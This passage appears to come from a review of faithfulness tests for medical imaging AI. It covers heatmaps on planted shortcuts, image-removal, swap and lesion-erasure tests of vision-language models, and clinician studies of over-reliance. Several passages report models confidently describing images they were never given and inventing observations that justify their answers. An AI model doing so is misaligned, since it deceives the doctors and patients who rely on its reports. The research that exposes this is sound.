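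The shortcuts did affect the maps. Averaged over hundreds of radiographs, the flawed networks' maps put more weight on the shoulders than the maps of networks trained without a shortcut. A hospital with one network and one patient's map cannot make this comparison. Viviano and colleagues caution that their datasets were small and the shortcuts extreme, and that a shortcut may lie inside the marked region, where none of these methods would suppress it. They did not test Grad-CAM, but they also found no reliable link between good maps and good diagnoses with integrated gradients or occlusion.

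### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Nobody knows for certain which cues an ordinary network uses, so it is hard to tell whether a heatmap has missed one. In two studies, researchers therefore planted a cue and checked that the network relied on it before looking at any explanation.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used hand and knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. The networks given hand radiographs estimated the patient's stage of growth. The researchers added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the hand images of children before puberty. They counted a network as flawed if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

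They compared heatmaps using a structural similarity score, where 1 means identical. The "ideal" map in the table marks only the tag.

| Comparison | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network's map of a tagged image and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network's map of a tagged image and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
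| Flawed and sound networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row is encouraging because all four methods marked the tag when the network relied on it. But they also marked it, only somewhat less clearly, when the network ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the network, but it doesn't prove that the network uses a shortcut. The third row concerns a user who doesn't suspect the tag and has only images without it. All the methods except guided backpropagation gave rather different maps for the two networks, but a heatmap can't mark a tag that isn't in the image. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

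Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. For flawed classifiers, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, so the maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Telling participants about possible shortcuts didn't change either rating. The only group that gave flawed classifiers a median of 2 knew about the possible shortcuts and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user names.

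*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. But a difference between the explanations of sound and flawed models is mainly useful to someone who has both models.

The 2022 study did not test Grad-CAM, but Sun, Koch and Baumgartner did in *Right for the Wrong Reason* (2023). They trained networks to detect cardiomegaly on CheXpert radiographs and added one of three cues: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area at the bottom. The cue appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the images with the disease and in none of the others. The test images had the same proportions, so the networks' AUC rose as the cue became more common, coming close to 1 at 100%, and choosing a network by AUC alone would have favored the most flawed one.

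Their main measure was the share of the cue's pixels that were among the top 10% in the heatmap. They counted only images on which adding the cue changed the diagnosis, so the network had certainly relied on it. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation performed poorly. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the cue, which fits its failure in the weight-scrambling test. Grad-CAM's blurriness does little to explain its poor score on the small tag, because a coarse patch that covered the tag would have received a perfect score.

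SHAP, which estimates the effect of each part of an image by hiding different combinations of parts, was the best method for an ordinary network. It was excellent at finding the tag but struggled with the bright lines, which don't fit neatly into its image segments. Attri-Net did best overall, but it is a classifier that first produces a map for each disease and then bases each diagnosis on that disease's map alone, so a hospital would have to use it in place of its existing network. Both methods were tested on cues that are easy to see once someone points them out, and the tests didn't include contrast or scanner type.

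### What a question can add

A doctor who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can ask a VQA system about it. The system can answer "Is there a chest drain?" even if the drain and the air share a cell of the heatmap. However, its answer to "Would you still diagnose a pneumothorax without the drain?" is not guaranteed to be faithful, and the same is true of any other explanation it gives.

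Measuring the drain's effect on the diagnosis requires removing it from the image and running the model again. Suppose painting over the drain lowers the predicted probability of pneumothorax from 0.95 to 0.30, while painting over an equally large strip elsewhere lowers it only to 0.93. The model then relies heavily on the drain, regardless of how it answers questions about the drain.

A VQA model could help with such tests by sorting thousands of radiographs by whether they show a drain. Researchers could then compare the diagnostic model's accuracy in the two groups. They would have to allow for the size of the pneumothorax, because small ones are harder to see and less likely to need a drain.

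*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses questions in a related way to check a classifier whose training images of pneumothorax all showed a drain. The prompt contains rows of radiographs, with highlights where one learned feature responds most strongly, and instructions to rate the highlighted structure from 0 (clear evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (clearly a spurious cue). It lists drains, wires, electrodes, image borders and printed text as examples of spurious cues. The ratings make the check more systematic, but they only describe what a feature responds to, so a high rating doesn't show how much the diagnosis depends on that feature.

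Large multimodal models can pick up such cues without anyone planting them. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) examined a model that had to tell normal from abnormal chest radiographs. One of the model's most used concepts responded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, which are signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. *MedQA-MM* (2026) lists similar cues in medical image questions, including drains, brand names on devices, the markers of portable scanners and arrows that point to the answer. It recommends removing the arrow and testing again, unless reading the arrow is part of the task.

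A tube or a disease is harder to remove convincingly than an arrow. *RoentMod* (2025) uses a generative model to alter findings on real radiographs, partly on the grounds that existing interpretability tools can identify shortcuts but not measure their effect. Researchers can use such a tool to add one disease to an image and see whether the scores for other diseases also rise.

However, the editing model may have learned shortcuts of its own. In *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025), an editor told to remove cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) also removed the patient's pacemaker, while leaving other devices in place. If a classifier's score for cardiomegaly fell after this edit, the cause could be the smaller heart or the missing pacemaker. To tell which, the researchers would need a third image with only the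 pacemaker removed.

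## Do current medical models answer from the radiograph, and can they point to their evidence?

A model that correctly answers "yes" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" may have detected the air around the lung, but it may instead have detected the chest drain used to treat it, or it may answer "yes" to most questions of this kind. Researchers can tell these cases apart by removing the radiograph, replacing it with another patient's, altering one part of it, or altering the question. If the model answers from the radiograph, its answer should change when the evidence does and otherwise stay the same.

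### Taking the image away

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from multiple-choice cases published by the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA. Each case has a short description of a patient and one or more images, from radiology, dermatology and other specialties. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy on the NEJM cases fell from 80.9% to 67.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.0% to 65.0%. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than four percentage points.

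A good doctor could also guess many of these diagnoses from the descriptions, so the scores alone don't show a fault in the models. Gu and colleagues picked out 175 questions that clinicians agreed need the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% of them right with the image and 37.7% without it, while guessing would get 20%. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other cases, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%, so the original options seem to have given some answers away. Without the image, GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions because it often refused to answer, which would be desirable in a hospital.

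Some models describe images they were never given. Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models described a non-existent image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked to diagnose a missing scan, it named a disease more often than it called the scan normal or declined. If an upload fails, such a model could report an emergency that the patient does not have.

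Asadi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 did worse on most types of question when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Measuring a question-only baseline by asking for guesses may therefore understate the language prior.

To get a cleaner benchmark, they dropped every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy on a set of microscopy questions fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Some of the fall comes from the filter, which keeps questions on which the model's prior is wrong, much as VQA-CP does.

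The newest models seem less likely to invent an image. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. When the researchers replaced 183 scans that showed a lesion with a plain grey image, no model reported the lesion, and all nine asked for a better image. The instructions listed asking for a better image as a possible reply, which may have helped.

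Passing this test shows little, because a model can notice that an image is blank and still answer "yes" to any real chest radiograph. A failure can also be hard to interpret. Lotfinia and colleagues showed open-weight models a photograph of a cat in place of each radiograph. Three models that do use radiographs answered "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding, so their accuracy was the share of those questions whose correct answer is "no". One of the three, Gemma 4, mostly declined to answer, on the grounds that "there is no chest".

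### Swapping one patient's radiograph for another's

Lotfinia and colleagues therefore relied mainly on swaps, which always leave the model with a real radiograph. When a model correctly answered a question about a finding, they repeated the question with another patient's image. The new patient had either the same label for the finding or the opposite one. A perfect model would change 0% of its answers when the labels matched and 100% when they were opposite.

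| System | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) | 22.3% | 53.6% | 63.4% |
| MedGemma 1.5 (4 billion) | 23.9% | 53.5% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL (32 billion) | 25.7% | 48.4% | 61.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 (119 billion) | 13.6% | 15.0% | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Med (7 billion) | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Image classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% | 66.0% |

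Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy on cases where "yes" is correct and on cases where "no" is correct, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The last column covers only questions that need the image. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about equally often in both versions, so its changes had little to do with the finding. The other three language models use the radiograph, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the opposite answer was correct for the new image. A simple classifier built on features from an image network, with no language model, did better than any of them.

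A model may also keep its answer because it misread the new radiograph, and the swap can't distinguish this from a model that hardly used the image. A changed answer doesn't prove that the model detected the disease either. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that the answer may depend on medical devices or other features that accompany the finding.

The averages combine findings with very different rates. When the label changed, the three language models and the classifier changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation, but three of the four changed less than 6% on atelectasis.

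Two radiologists also answered 200 of the questions, half with the finding present and half without. They got 86% and 82% right, while the systems got 50% to 73%. This balance matters to the comparison, because on the part of the data where every patient has the finding, a language model that never received an image scored 91.8% by usually answering "yes".

These systems are all open-weight, and stronger commercial models may do better. Gu and colleagues ran a related test on 40 journal cases, replacing each image with one that fitted a different answer option. GPT-5 picked the right answer in 83.3% of cases with the original image and 51.7% with the new one, so it did follow the new image about half the time. The researchers see the drop as a sign of brittle reasoning, though they note that the new images may have been harder.

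### Changing one region or one word

In *Localizing Before Answering*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) made smaller changes than a swap, which alters everything about the patient at once. Their benchmark, HEAL-MedVQA, has about 67,000 question-answer pairs on chest radiographs from two public collections, MIMIC-CXR and VinDr-CXR. About two thirds are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the right lower lung has pneumonia.

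The researchers generated the answers by comparing boxes around diseases with outlines of eight chest regions. They counted a disease as belonging to a region if more than half of its box lay inside the region's outline. Three radiologists drew the outlines for the test images, and software drew them for the training images. The outlines mark whole regions, such as the right lower lung, and don't show where in a region a disease such as pneumonia is.

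The benchmark has two tests, which both start from questions that the model correctly answered with "yes":

1. In the textual test, the researchers replace the region or the disease in the question. A question about pneumonia in the left lower lung might become one about the right upper lung.
2. In the visual test, they keep the question and change the image. They cut the region in question out of the radiograph of a patient without the disease, resize it, and blend it into the original radiograph.

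In both tests the answer should change to "no", and the score is the share of answers that do. Each cell shows the MIMIC-CXR result first and the VinDr-CXR result second.

| Model | New region in the question | New disease in the question | New region in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 53%, 52% | 51%, 49% | 41%, 40% |
| GPT-4o | 59%, 51% | 60%, 60% | 56%, 58% |
| CheXagent | 62%, 69% | 65%, 65% | 63%, 67% |
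| BioMedGPT | 69%, 62% | 61%, 61% | 65%, 65% |
| LLaVA-Med | 76%, 75% | 76%, 73% | 70%, 68% |
| LobA | 79%, 77% | 80%, 75% | 73%, 70% |

LobA is the researchers' own method. Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o are long out of date, and they were also at a disadvantage because the researchers had trained the open models further on the benchmark's training questions. That training probably explains LLaVA-Med's good result. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything in the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, but the training questions here include many about diseases the patient doesn't have.

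These scores are harder to interpret than those from the swaps. A model that guessed "yes" or "no" with equal probability would change half of its "yes" answers, close to several of the scores for Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o. Knowing which diseases occur where also raises a model's score on the textual test, since it can reject "pneumonia in the heart" without using the image. In the visual test, a model could answer "no" because the blended patch looks odd. Pasting in the same region from a patient who does have the disease would show how often that happens, because the answer should then remain "yes".

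### Localizing before answering

Nguyen and colleagues built LobA, short for "Localize-before-Answer", on top of LLaVA-Med. The model begins its reply with the name of the relevant region, followed by a special marker. A separate segmentation network uses the model's internal vector for that marker to outline the region on the radiograph.

The system then feeds the outline back into the model. Inside the image encoder, it adds log β to the attention score of every patch within the outline before the softmax. With β = 2, the value used in the system, each of these patches counts double before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. In the earlier three-region example, doubling region B would raise its weight from 0.24 to 0.39 and lower region A's from 0.67 to 0.53.

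Finally, the system compares the model's word probabilities with and without the highlighting and exaggerates the difference:

p = softmax((1 + α)·log p_with − α·log p_without)

Here α is 0.3. Suppose the highlighting raises the probability of "no" from 0.40 to 0.55. The formula raises it further, to about 0.59.

LobA did modestly better than a LLaVA-Med model given the same further training. On MIMIC-CXR, the F1 score rose from 0.722 to 0.752 for yes-or-no questions and from 0.551 to 0.581 for open-ended ones. The visual test score rose by about four points on MIMIC-CXR and two on VinDr-CXR. Most of the gain in F1 came from the highlighting. A version that learned to outline regions but did not highlight them was slightly better than LLaVA-Med on yes-or-no questions and slightly worse on open-ended ones.

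Shrestha and colleagues' random cues raise the question of whether highlighting any region would have helped as much. There is some evidence that it would not, because LobA did slightly worse than the comparison method on the 9% of test questions where the outline was very poor. But those radiographs may also have been harder, so deliberately highlighting the wrong region would be a better control.

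Unlike most displayed heatmaps, the outline affects LobA's answer. But it adds little for a doctor who asked about the right lower lung, because it only shows where that region is.

### Erasing the finding

Gurram and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model uses the disease itself. They took images on which experts had outlined a lesion, and an image-editing program filled the outline with plausible tissue. As a control, the program filled an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. Their main measure compares the two:

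gap = share of erased images on which the model denies the lesion − share of control images on which it denies the lesion

A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and so does a model that answers "no" whenever an image looks edited. The main test has 219 lesions on colonoscopy, chest X-ray, ultrasound, MRI and CT images. The table shows four of the nine commercial models, along with MedScope-4B, a small model the researchers trained on images edited in this way. The second column combines the original and control images.

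| Model | Lesion images answered correctly | Lesion still reported after erasure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 0.470 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 0.269 |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 0.758 |

Models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ by 20 points in how often they report a lesion that has been erased from the image. Some of those reports may have been correct, because the editing did not always seem to remove the finding. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist reviewed 36 of the erased images without knowing which images were edited, and judged the finding present in 16. On the other 20, the nine models still reported it 43.3% of the time, so imperfect editing explains only part of the result.

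The result for chest radiographs is worse, though it comes from a separate set with only 36 lesions. The gap for Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra was between 0.000 and 0.083, so erasing the lesion changed their answers barely more than editing another part of the image. I would treat this as a warning rather than a settled result, because the set is small and the radiologist doubted many of the erasures.

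MedScope-4B shows that training can improve a model's score without making it better at reading images. It missed all 100 cases of pneumothorax in unedited radiographs from new patients. The first stage of its training had included only four images of pneumothorax, and most of the questions that named the disease had the answer "absent". The researchers then added radiographs of 150 patients with pneumothorax and 150 without, and the retrained model found 53 of the 100 cases. On pairs of unedited frames from the same colonoscopy, one with a polyp and one without, MedScope-4B did no better than the model it was built from.

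### Answers that come with a box

Some newer systems return a marked region with the answer, which seems to be what a doctor would want when asking "Where do you see that?" The largest chest radiograph dataset that pairs answers with marked regions is *GEMeX* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which has 1.6 million questions about 151,000 images. The questions are open-ended, yes-or-no, single-choice or multiple-choice, and each has an answer, a written reason and one or more boxes on the image.

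In one example, the question is what could cause the blunting of the right costophrenic angle, the corner where the diaphragm meets the chest wall. The answer is overlying soft tissue or a small pleural effusion. The written reason adds that an effusion "cannot be excluded", and the box covers the lower part of the right lung.

The boxes and reasons come mostly from the text of radiologists' reports. A medical language model matched each sentence of a report to one of 30 chest regions. GPT-4o then wrote questions, answers and reasons from the matched sentences, and a program converted each region into a box. A box therefore marks the region that the report mentions, not the outline of the finding. For the 300 test images, radiologists checked 3,291 questions, corrected about ten answers and three locations, and wrote roughly 600 more questions.

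A later version of *GEMeX* (2024) compares 12 existing models with a version of LLaVA-Med trained on the new data. GPT-4o grades the written output against the reference, and IoU measures how much the predicted and reference boxes overlap. The first three rows give accuracy.

| | GPT-4o mini | LLaVA-Med trained on GEMeX | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 59.3% | 77.4% | 48.8% |
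| Single-choice questions | 59.0% | 73.1% | 25.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 49.1% | 67.4% | 7.5% |
| Written output, average grade | 82.3 | 86.0 | – |
| Box overlap (IoU), by question type | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.48 to 0.55 | – |

GPT-4o mini's writing was graded nearly as high as the trained model's, although its answers to yes-or-no questions were not much better than guessing, so a fluent reason is apparently easy to produce. The paper concludes from GPT-4o mini's poor bounding boxes that the model relies on shortcuts, but *ConFoThinking* found that a model can use the right region and still write the wrong coordinates.

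The trained model's better boxes don't show that it used those regions either. A model could learn to put a box in a certain place whenever the wording includes "right costophrenic angle", so these scores should also be compared with an average-location baseline like the one Arun and colleagues used.

*ChEX* (Müller, Kaissis and Rueckert, 2024) tied the text more closely to the box. A user can type a short phrase, such as "pleural effusion in the right lung", or draw a box. For a phrase, the model predicts up to three boxes and combines their image features into a single vector. A small language model then writes a sentence from that vector. If the user draws a box, the system skips the prediction step and uses the features from that box.

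The phrase does change where ChEX draws its boxes. When a patient had the same finding in both lungs, adding "in the right lung" moved the boxes to that side. When the finding was in only one lung and the user asked about the other, the boxes moved away from the finding to the lung the user named. ChEX's descriptions were most accurate when it was given both a phrase and a box. When it was given a sentence from a report and asked where the finding was, its boxes had an average IoU of 0.475, compared with 0.535 for a model built only for that task.

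ChEX can't compare two regions or answer more complicated questions, because it was trained on report sentences, not question-answer pairs. Its answers also sometimes mention changes since an earlier radiograph that it was never given, because real reports often mention such changes.

Müller and colleagues gave ChEX's sentence generator access to the whole image as well as the box, so ChEX might mark the air of a pneumothorax but write "pneumothorax" because of a drain outside the box.

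Newer systems still have trouble placing several boxes at once. *When Models Learn to Ask Why* (2026) presents MedCausalX, which locates the anatomy before it describes the disease. When there were several regions to find, it scored 29.8% on a measure that penalizes both missed and false regions, the best result in the paper's comparison. The paper says its training enforces a faithful link between regions and words, but an overlap score can't establish that the link is faithful.

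### Testing whether the model used the marked region

A box that a model adds to its answer is another output and needs its own test. The covering test that Faruqui and Dubey's networks still need would also work here, by hiding the area inside the box. If hiding that area changes 60 of 100 correct answers and hiding an equally large area elsewhere changes 5, the model's answers depend on something inside the box. If the numbers are 20 and 18, the box explains little about how the model reached its answers.

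Lotfinia and colleagues ran this test with boxes drawn by radiologists rather than by the models. They used 452 radiographs that showed the finding and put a black rectangle over either the box or a comparable place, usually the mirror position on the other side of the chest. The table shows how many correct answers changed.

| System | Marked region hidden | Comparable region hidden |
|---|---|---|
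| MedGemma 1.5 | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Image classifier | 6.3% | 2.8% |

MedGemma 1.5 and Gemma 4 depended to some extent on the marked region. For Qwen3-VL, the region mattered little more than its mirror image. But in all three models, most correct answers stayed correct when the marked evidence was removed.

The same was true of the two radiologists who read 100 of these cases. Hiding the box changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's. They had been told to judge from the rest of the image if the rectangle covered what they needed, and a finding often extends beyond its box. When two radiologists rated 120 of the boxes, one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the disease,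 unless the box covers all of it.

You can't tell from a model's confidence which answers depended on the boxed region. Qwen3-VL's confidence averaged 82% for correct answers that changed when the region was hidden and 94% for those that didn't. The gap may exist partly because the most obvious cases show signs of disease in several places.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) applies a similar test to regions highlighted by the models' own heatmaps. It uses occlusion with 256 small patches to check whether the patches the heatmap ranks highly are the ones that affect the answer. It also checks whether the heatmap overlaps more with the expert's box than with shifted, distant or randomly sized boxes, and how well it matches radiologists' outlines. Every medical vision-language model in the study failed at least one of these three checks, while the ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed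 them all.

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) edits the region that experts marked and keeps only the questions on which this changes the model's answer. Because the model is known to rely on that region for these questions, a heatmap that misses it is wrong. Saporta and colleagues could not use their localization scores to distinguish a wrong heatmap from a model that relied on other parts of the image.

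*Don't Just Look, Intervene* (Jojic, Li and Zhou, 2026) identifies evidence in general images without using experts. It alters many candidate regions, records how much each change affects several models' answers, and labels the influential regions as evidence. Training with these labels helped other models. On radiographs, the same procedure could label a chest drain as evidence of pneumothorax, so a radiologist would still have to check which influential regions are medically relevant.

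### Testing the written reason

A written reason can fail in the same way as a box. Asadi and colleagues noticed that models without an image often described one that would justify their answer instead of mentioning the clues they had used. These descriptions were not noticeably different from those the models wrote with a real image. Gu and colleagues found similar examples when they reviewed explanations by hand, including correct answers with invented observations. Reading an explanation more carefully would not reveal that its observations were invented, and neither would the extra reasoning stages of a system like MedXplain-VQA.

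If the model writes that it sees the edge of the lung near the top of the chest, one can paint over that edge and ask again. If the model still describes the edge, its description didn't come from the image. *CheXthought* (2026) sets out a test of this kind, which covers the relevant region with black pixels and measures the share of cases where the model still reports the finding. The test needs the same control as a box, since a model may drop a finding merely because a black rectangle is unusual.

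Gurram and colleagues included that control when they asked for free descriptions of 36 images with lesions. The gap between erased and control images was 0.31 to 0.36 for Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The models' descriptions therefore depend on the lesion to some degree, but a doctor can't tell from a single description whether that one does.

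## Do these explanations help the people who use them?

A doctor using one of these models gets an answer, perhaps with a heatmap or a written reason, and has to decide whether to believe it. To find out whether the explanation helps, researchers compare people who see it with people who don't, ideally on a set of cases that includes some the model gets wrong.

### Predicting what a model will do

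In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues reasoned that someone who understands a model should be able to predict it. They gave 280 online workers one of two tasks involving the co-attention model of Lu and colleagues. In failure prediction, a worker saw a photograph and a question and guessed whether the model would answer correctly. In answer prediction, the worker guessed the model's exact answer, right or wrong.

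Each worker considered one question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What room is this?", for 100 photographs. Some workers got immediate feedback on what the model had done for the first 50. Nobody got feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

| | Failure prediction | Answer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "correct", or the model's usual answer to that question | 58.3% | 31.4% |
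| Workers without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| Workers with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Fifty examples were enough for workers who received feedback to learn, in effect, the model's language prior. The model often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed, and it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" instead of a clock time.

Other workers also saw one of three explanations: an attention map over the image and the words of the question, a Grad-CAM map for the model's top answer, or a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. None made a statistically significant difference to either task, with or without feedback.

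The study could have missed a modest benefit from the maps, because its 280 workers were spread over two tasks, seven questions and several conditions. The maps do seem to contain some information about failures. A small network given the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted failures with 73.1% accuracy, compared with 65% for one given the question and ordinary image features. But that network was trained on a large part of the VQA data, not on 50 examples. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

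### When the explanation gives the answer away

In *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), Park, Hendricks and colleagues got a much more favourable result. They collected VQA-X, a dataset of about 33,000 question-answer pairs about photographs, with about 42,000 human-written reasons for the answers. Their model answers the question, then uses attention to mark a region of the image and writes a reason, such as "because there are waves and foam".

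They asked people to judge whether the model had answered correctly, on a set where half of its answers were right.

| What the judges saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.5% |
| Written reason from a version without attention | 61.5% |
| Text from a version trained on image descriptions, with attention | 66.5% |
| Written reason and marked region from the full model | 70.0% |

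The judges also saw the correct answer, but not the model's. Because the model writes its reason to fit its own answer, the reason often reveals that answer, which judges could then compare with the correct one. If the question is "Is the water calm?", the correct answer is "no", and the reason is "because there are no waves", a judge can infer that the model wrongly answered "yes" without understanding how it works. The workers in the other study knew neither answer, and a heatmap reveals much less about the model's answer than a sentence does.

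That difference could account for most of the disagreement between the studies, but this is uncertain because they also used different models and questions, and Park and colleagues did not report how many judges took part. They also had no condition with the marked region alone. The version with attention produced better reasons, so some of the improvement from 61.5% to 70.0% may come from the text rather than the pointing.

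A doctor is in the opposite position to these judges. The doctor can see the AI's answer and is trying to find out the correct one. A reason that only restates the AI's answer would help the judges but not the doctor.

Attention maps did better in a third study, where people judged a model's general abilities. Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, had users rank four types of question (actions, attributes, objects and counting) by how well a model handled them. All users saw the model's top five answers with their probabilities, and half also saw its attention maps. For one of the two models, the correlation between the users' ranking and the true one was 0.921 with maps and 0.611 without by the end of the study. For the other, it was 0.805 and 0.757, which was not a significant difference.

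Each group had only ten people. The two groups without maps differed by 0.146, although the correct ranking was the same for both models, so chance may have contributed to the large effect. Knowing that a model is bad at counting is useful, but users can't tell from this which of its counts are wrong.

### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from faulty models, using models built to be faulty. The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who worked in hospitals across 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic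 obstructive pulmonary disease.

Participants' baseline accuracy, measured on two cases without AI, was 73.0%. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations (heatmaps). The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

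| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect. The extra 1.5 points with the standard model is also small compared with the uncertainty in both figures.

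The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard ones raised it. At these rates, predictions without heatmaps would make clinicians less accurate overall if more than about one in five were biased. With heatmaps, the threshold would be about one in three, though both figures are rough.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps in this study showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Heatmaps have helped researchers find wrong cues of this kind, but the clinicians did not recover from the bad advice, so a map can be faithful to the model and still fail to help the reader. The clinicians possibly did worse because researchers compare many maps and look for faults, whereas a clinician sees one map and is thinking about the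 patient. A patch over the bones of the chest is also much less conspicuous than a patch over a letter in the corner.

### Written reasons and over-reliance

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heatmaps with written reasons. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest radiographs but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 radiographs, 20 in each of four conditions: no explanation, a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written reason, or both.

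For each radiograph, the AI suggested one finding, and the participant chose "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The AI was right 70% of the time. Participants believed they were using four different AIs, but the same image classifier made all the predictions.

Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. But when the AI was wrong, participants with only a written reason were 6.2 points less accurate than those with a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. They also agreed with the AI more often overall, 67.3% of the time compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. This is over-reliance, or following advice without enough scrutiny to notice when it is wrong.

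People are likely to rely too much on the system because it first picks a finding and then writes a reason for it, in the style of the radiologists' reports it learned from. Even a wrong finding comes with a fluent argument in its favour.

Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, on a scale from 1 to 7, which is a separate matter from faithfulness. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the middle of the ratings and named the four combinations:

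| | Explanation in the lower half | Explanation in the upper half |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Confusing | Convincing |
| AI wrong | Revealing | Misleading |

A mostly correct explanation can still mislead if it describes a hazy area accurately but attributes it to the wrong disease. In one of the study's examples, the AI wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs) with a highly rated explanation, which led participants to agree. Across such cases, participants given a written explanation were 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong suggestion than those given no explanation.

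Explanations helped most when their quality matched the AI's, in the "convincing" and "revealing" cases. In these cases, participants were right about 84% of the time with both a heatmap and a written reason, about 79% with a heatmap alone, and about 77% with a written reason alone or no explanation. When the quality did not match, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 percentage points.

This does not mean that a hospital should simply show both types of explanation. Nobody can ensure that only matching cases occur, and a reader who knew which cases matched would already know whether the AI was right. The researchers also chose the 80 radiographs so that good and bad explanations were about equally common, which may not be true in practice. And because they rated each type of explanation separately, the radiographs that matched for heatmaps were not necessarily the ones that matched for written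 reasons.

Visual explanations can also lead to over-reliance. Physicians tend to accept an AI's advice faster when it comes with a box around the suspicious area than with a typical example of the disease. The box makes them more accurate when the advice is correct, but it also makes them agree faster with wrong advice.

### Reading the same scans twice

The best result for heatmaps comes from *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images without help and then again with Grad-CAM maps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, which cut mistakes from about 30 images per radiologist to about one. Their reading time fell by about a quarter.

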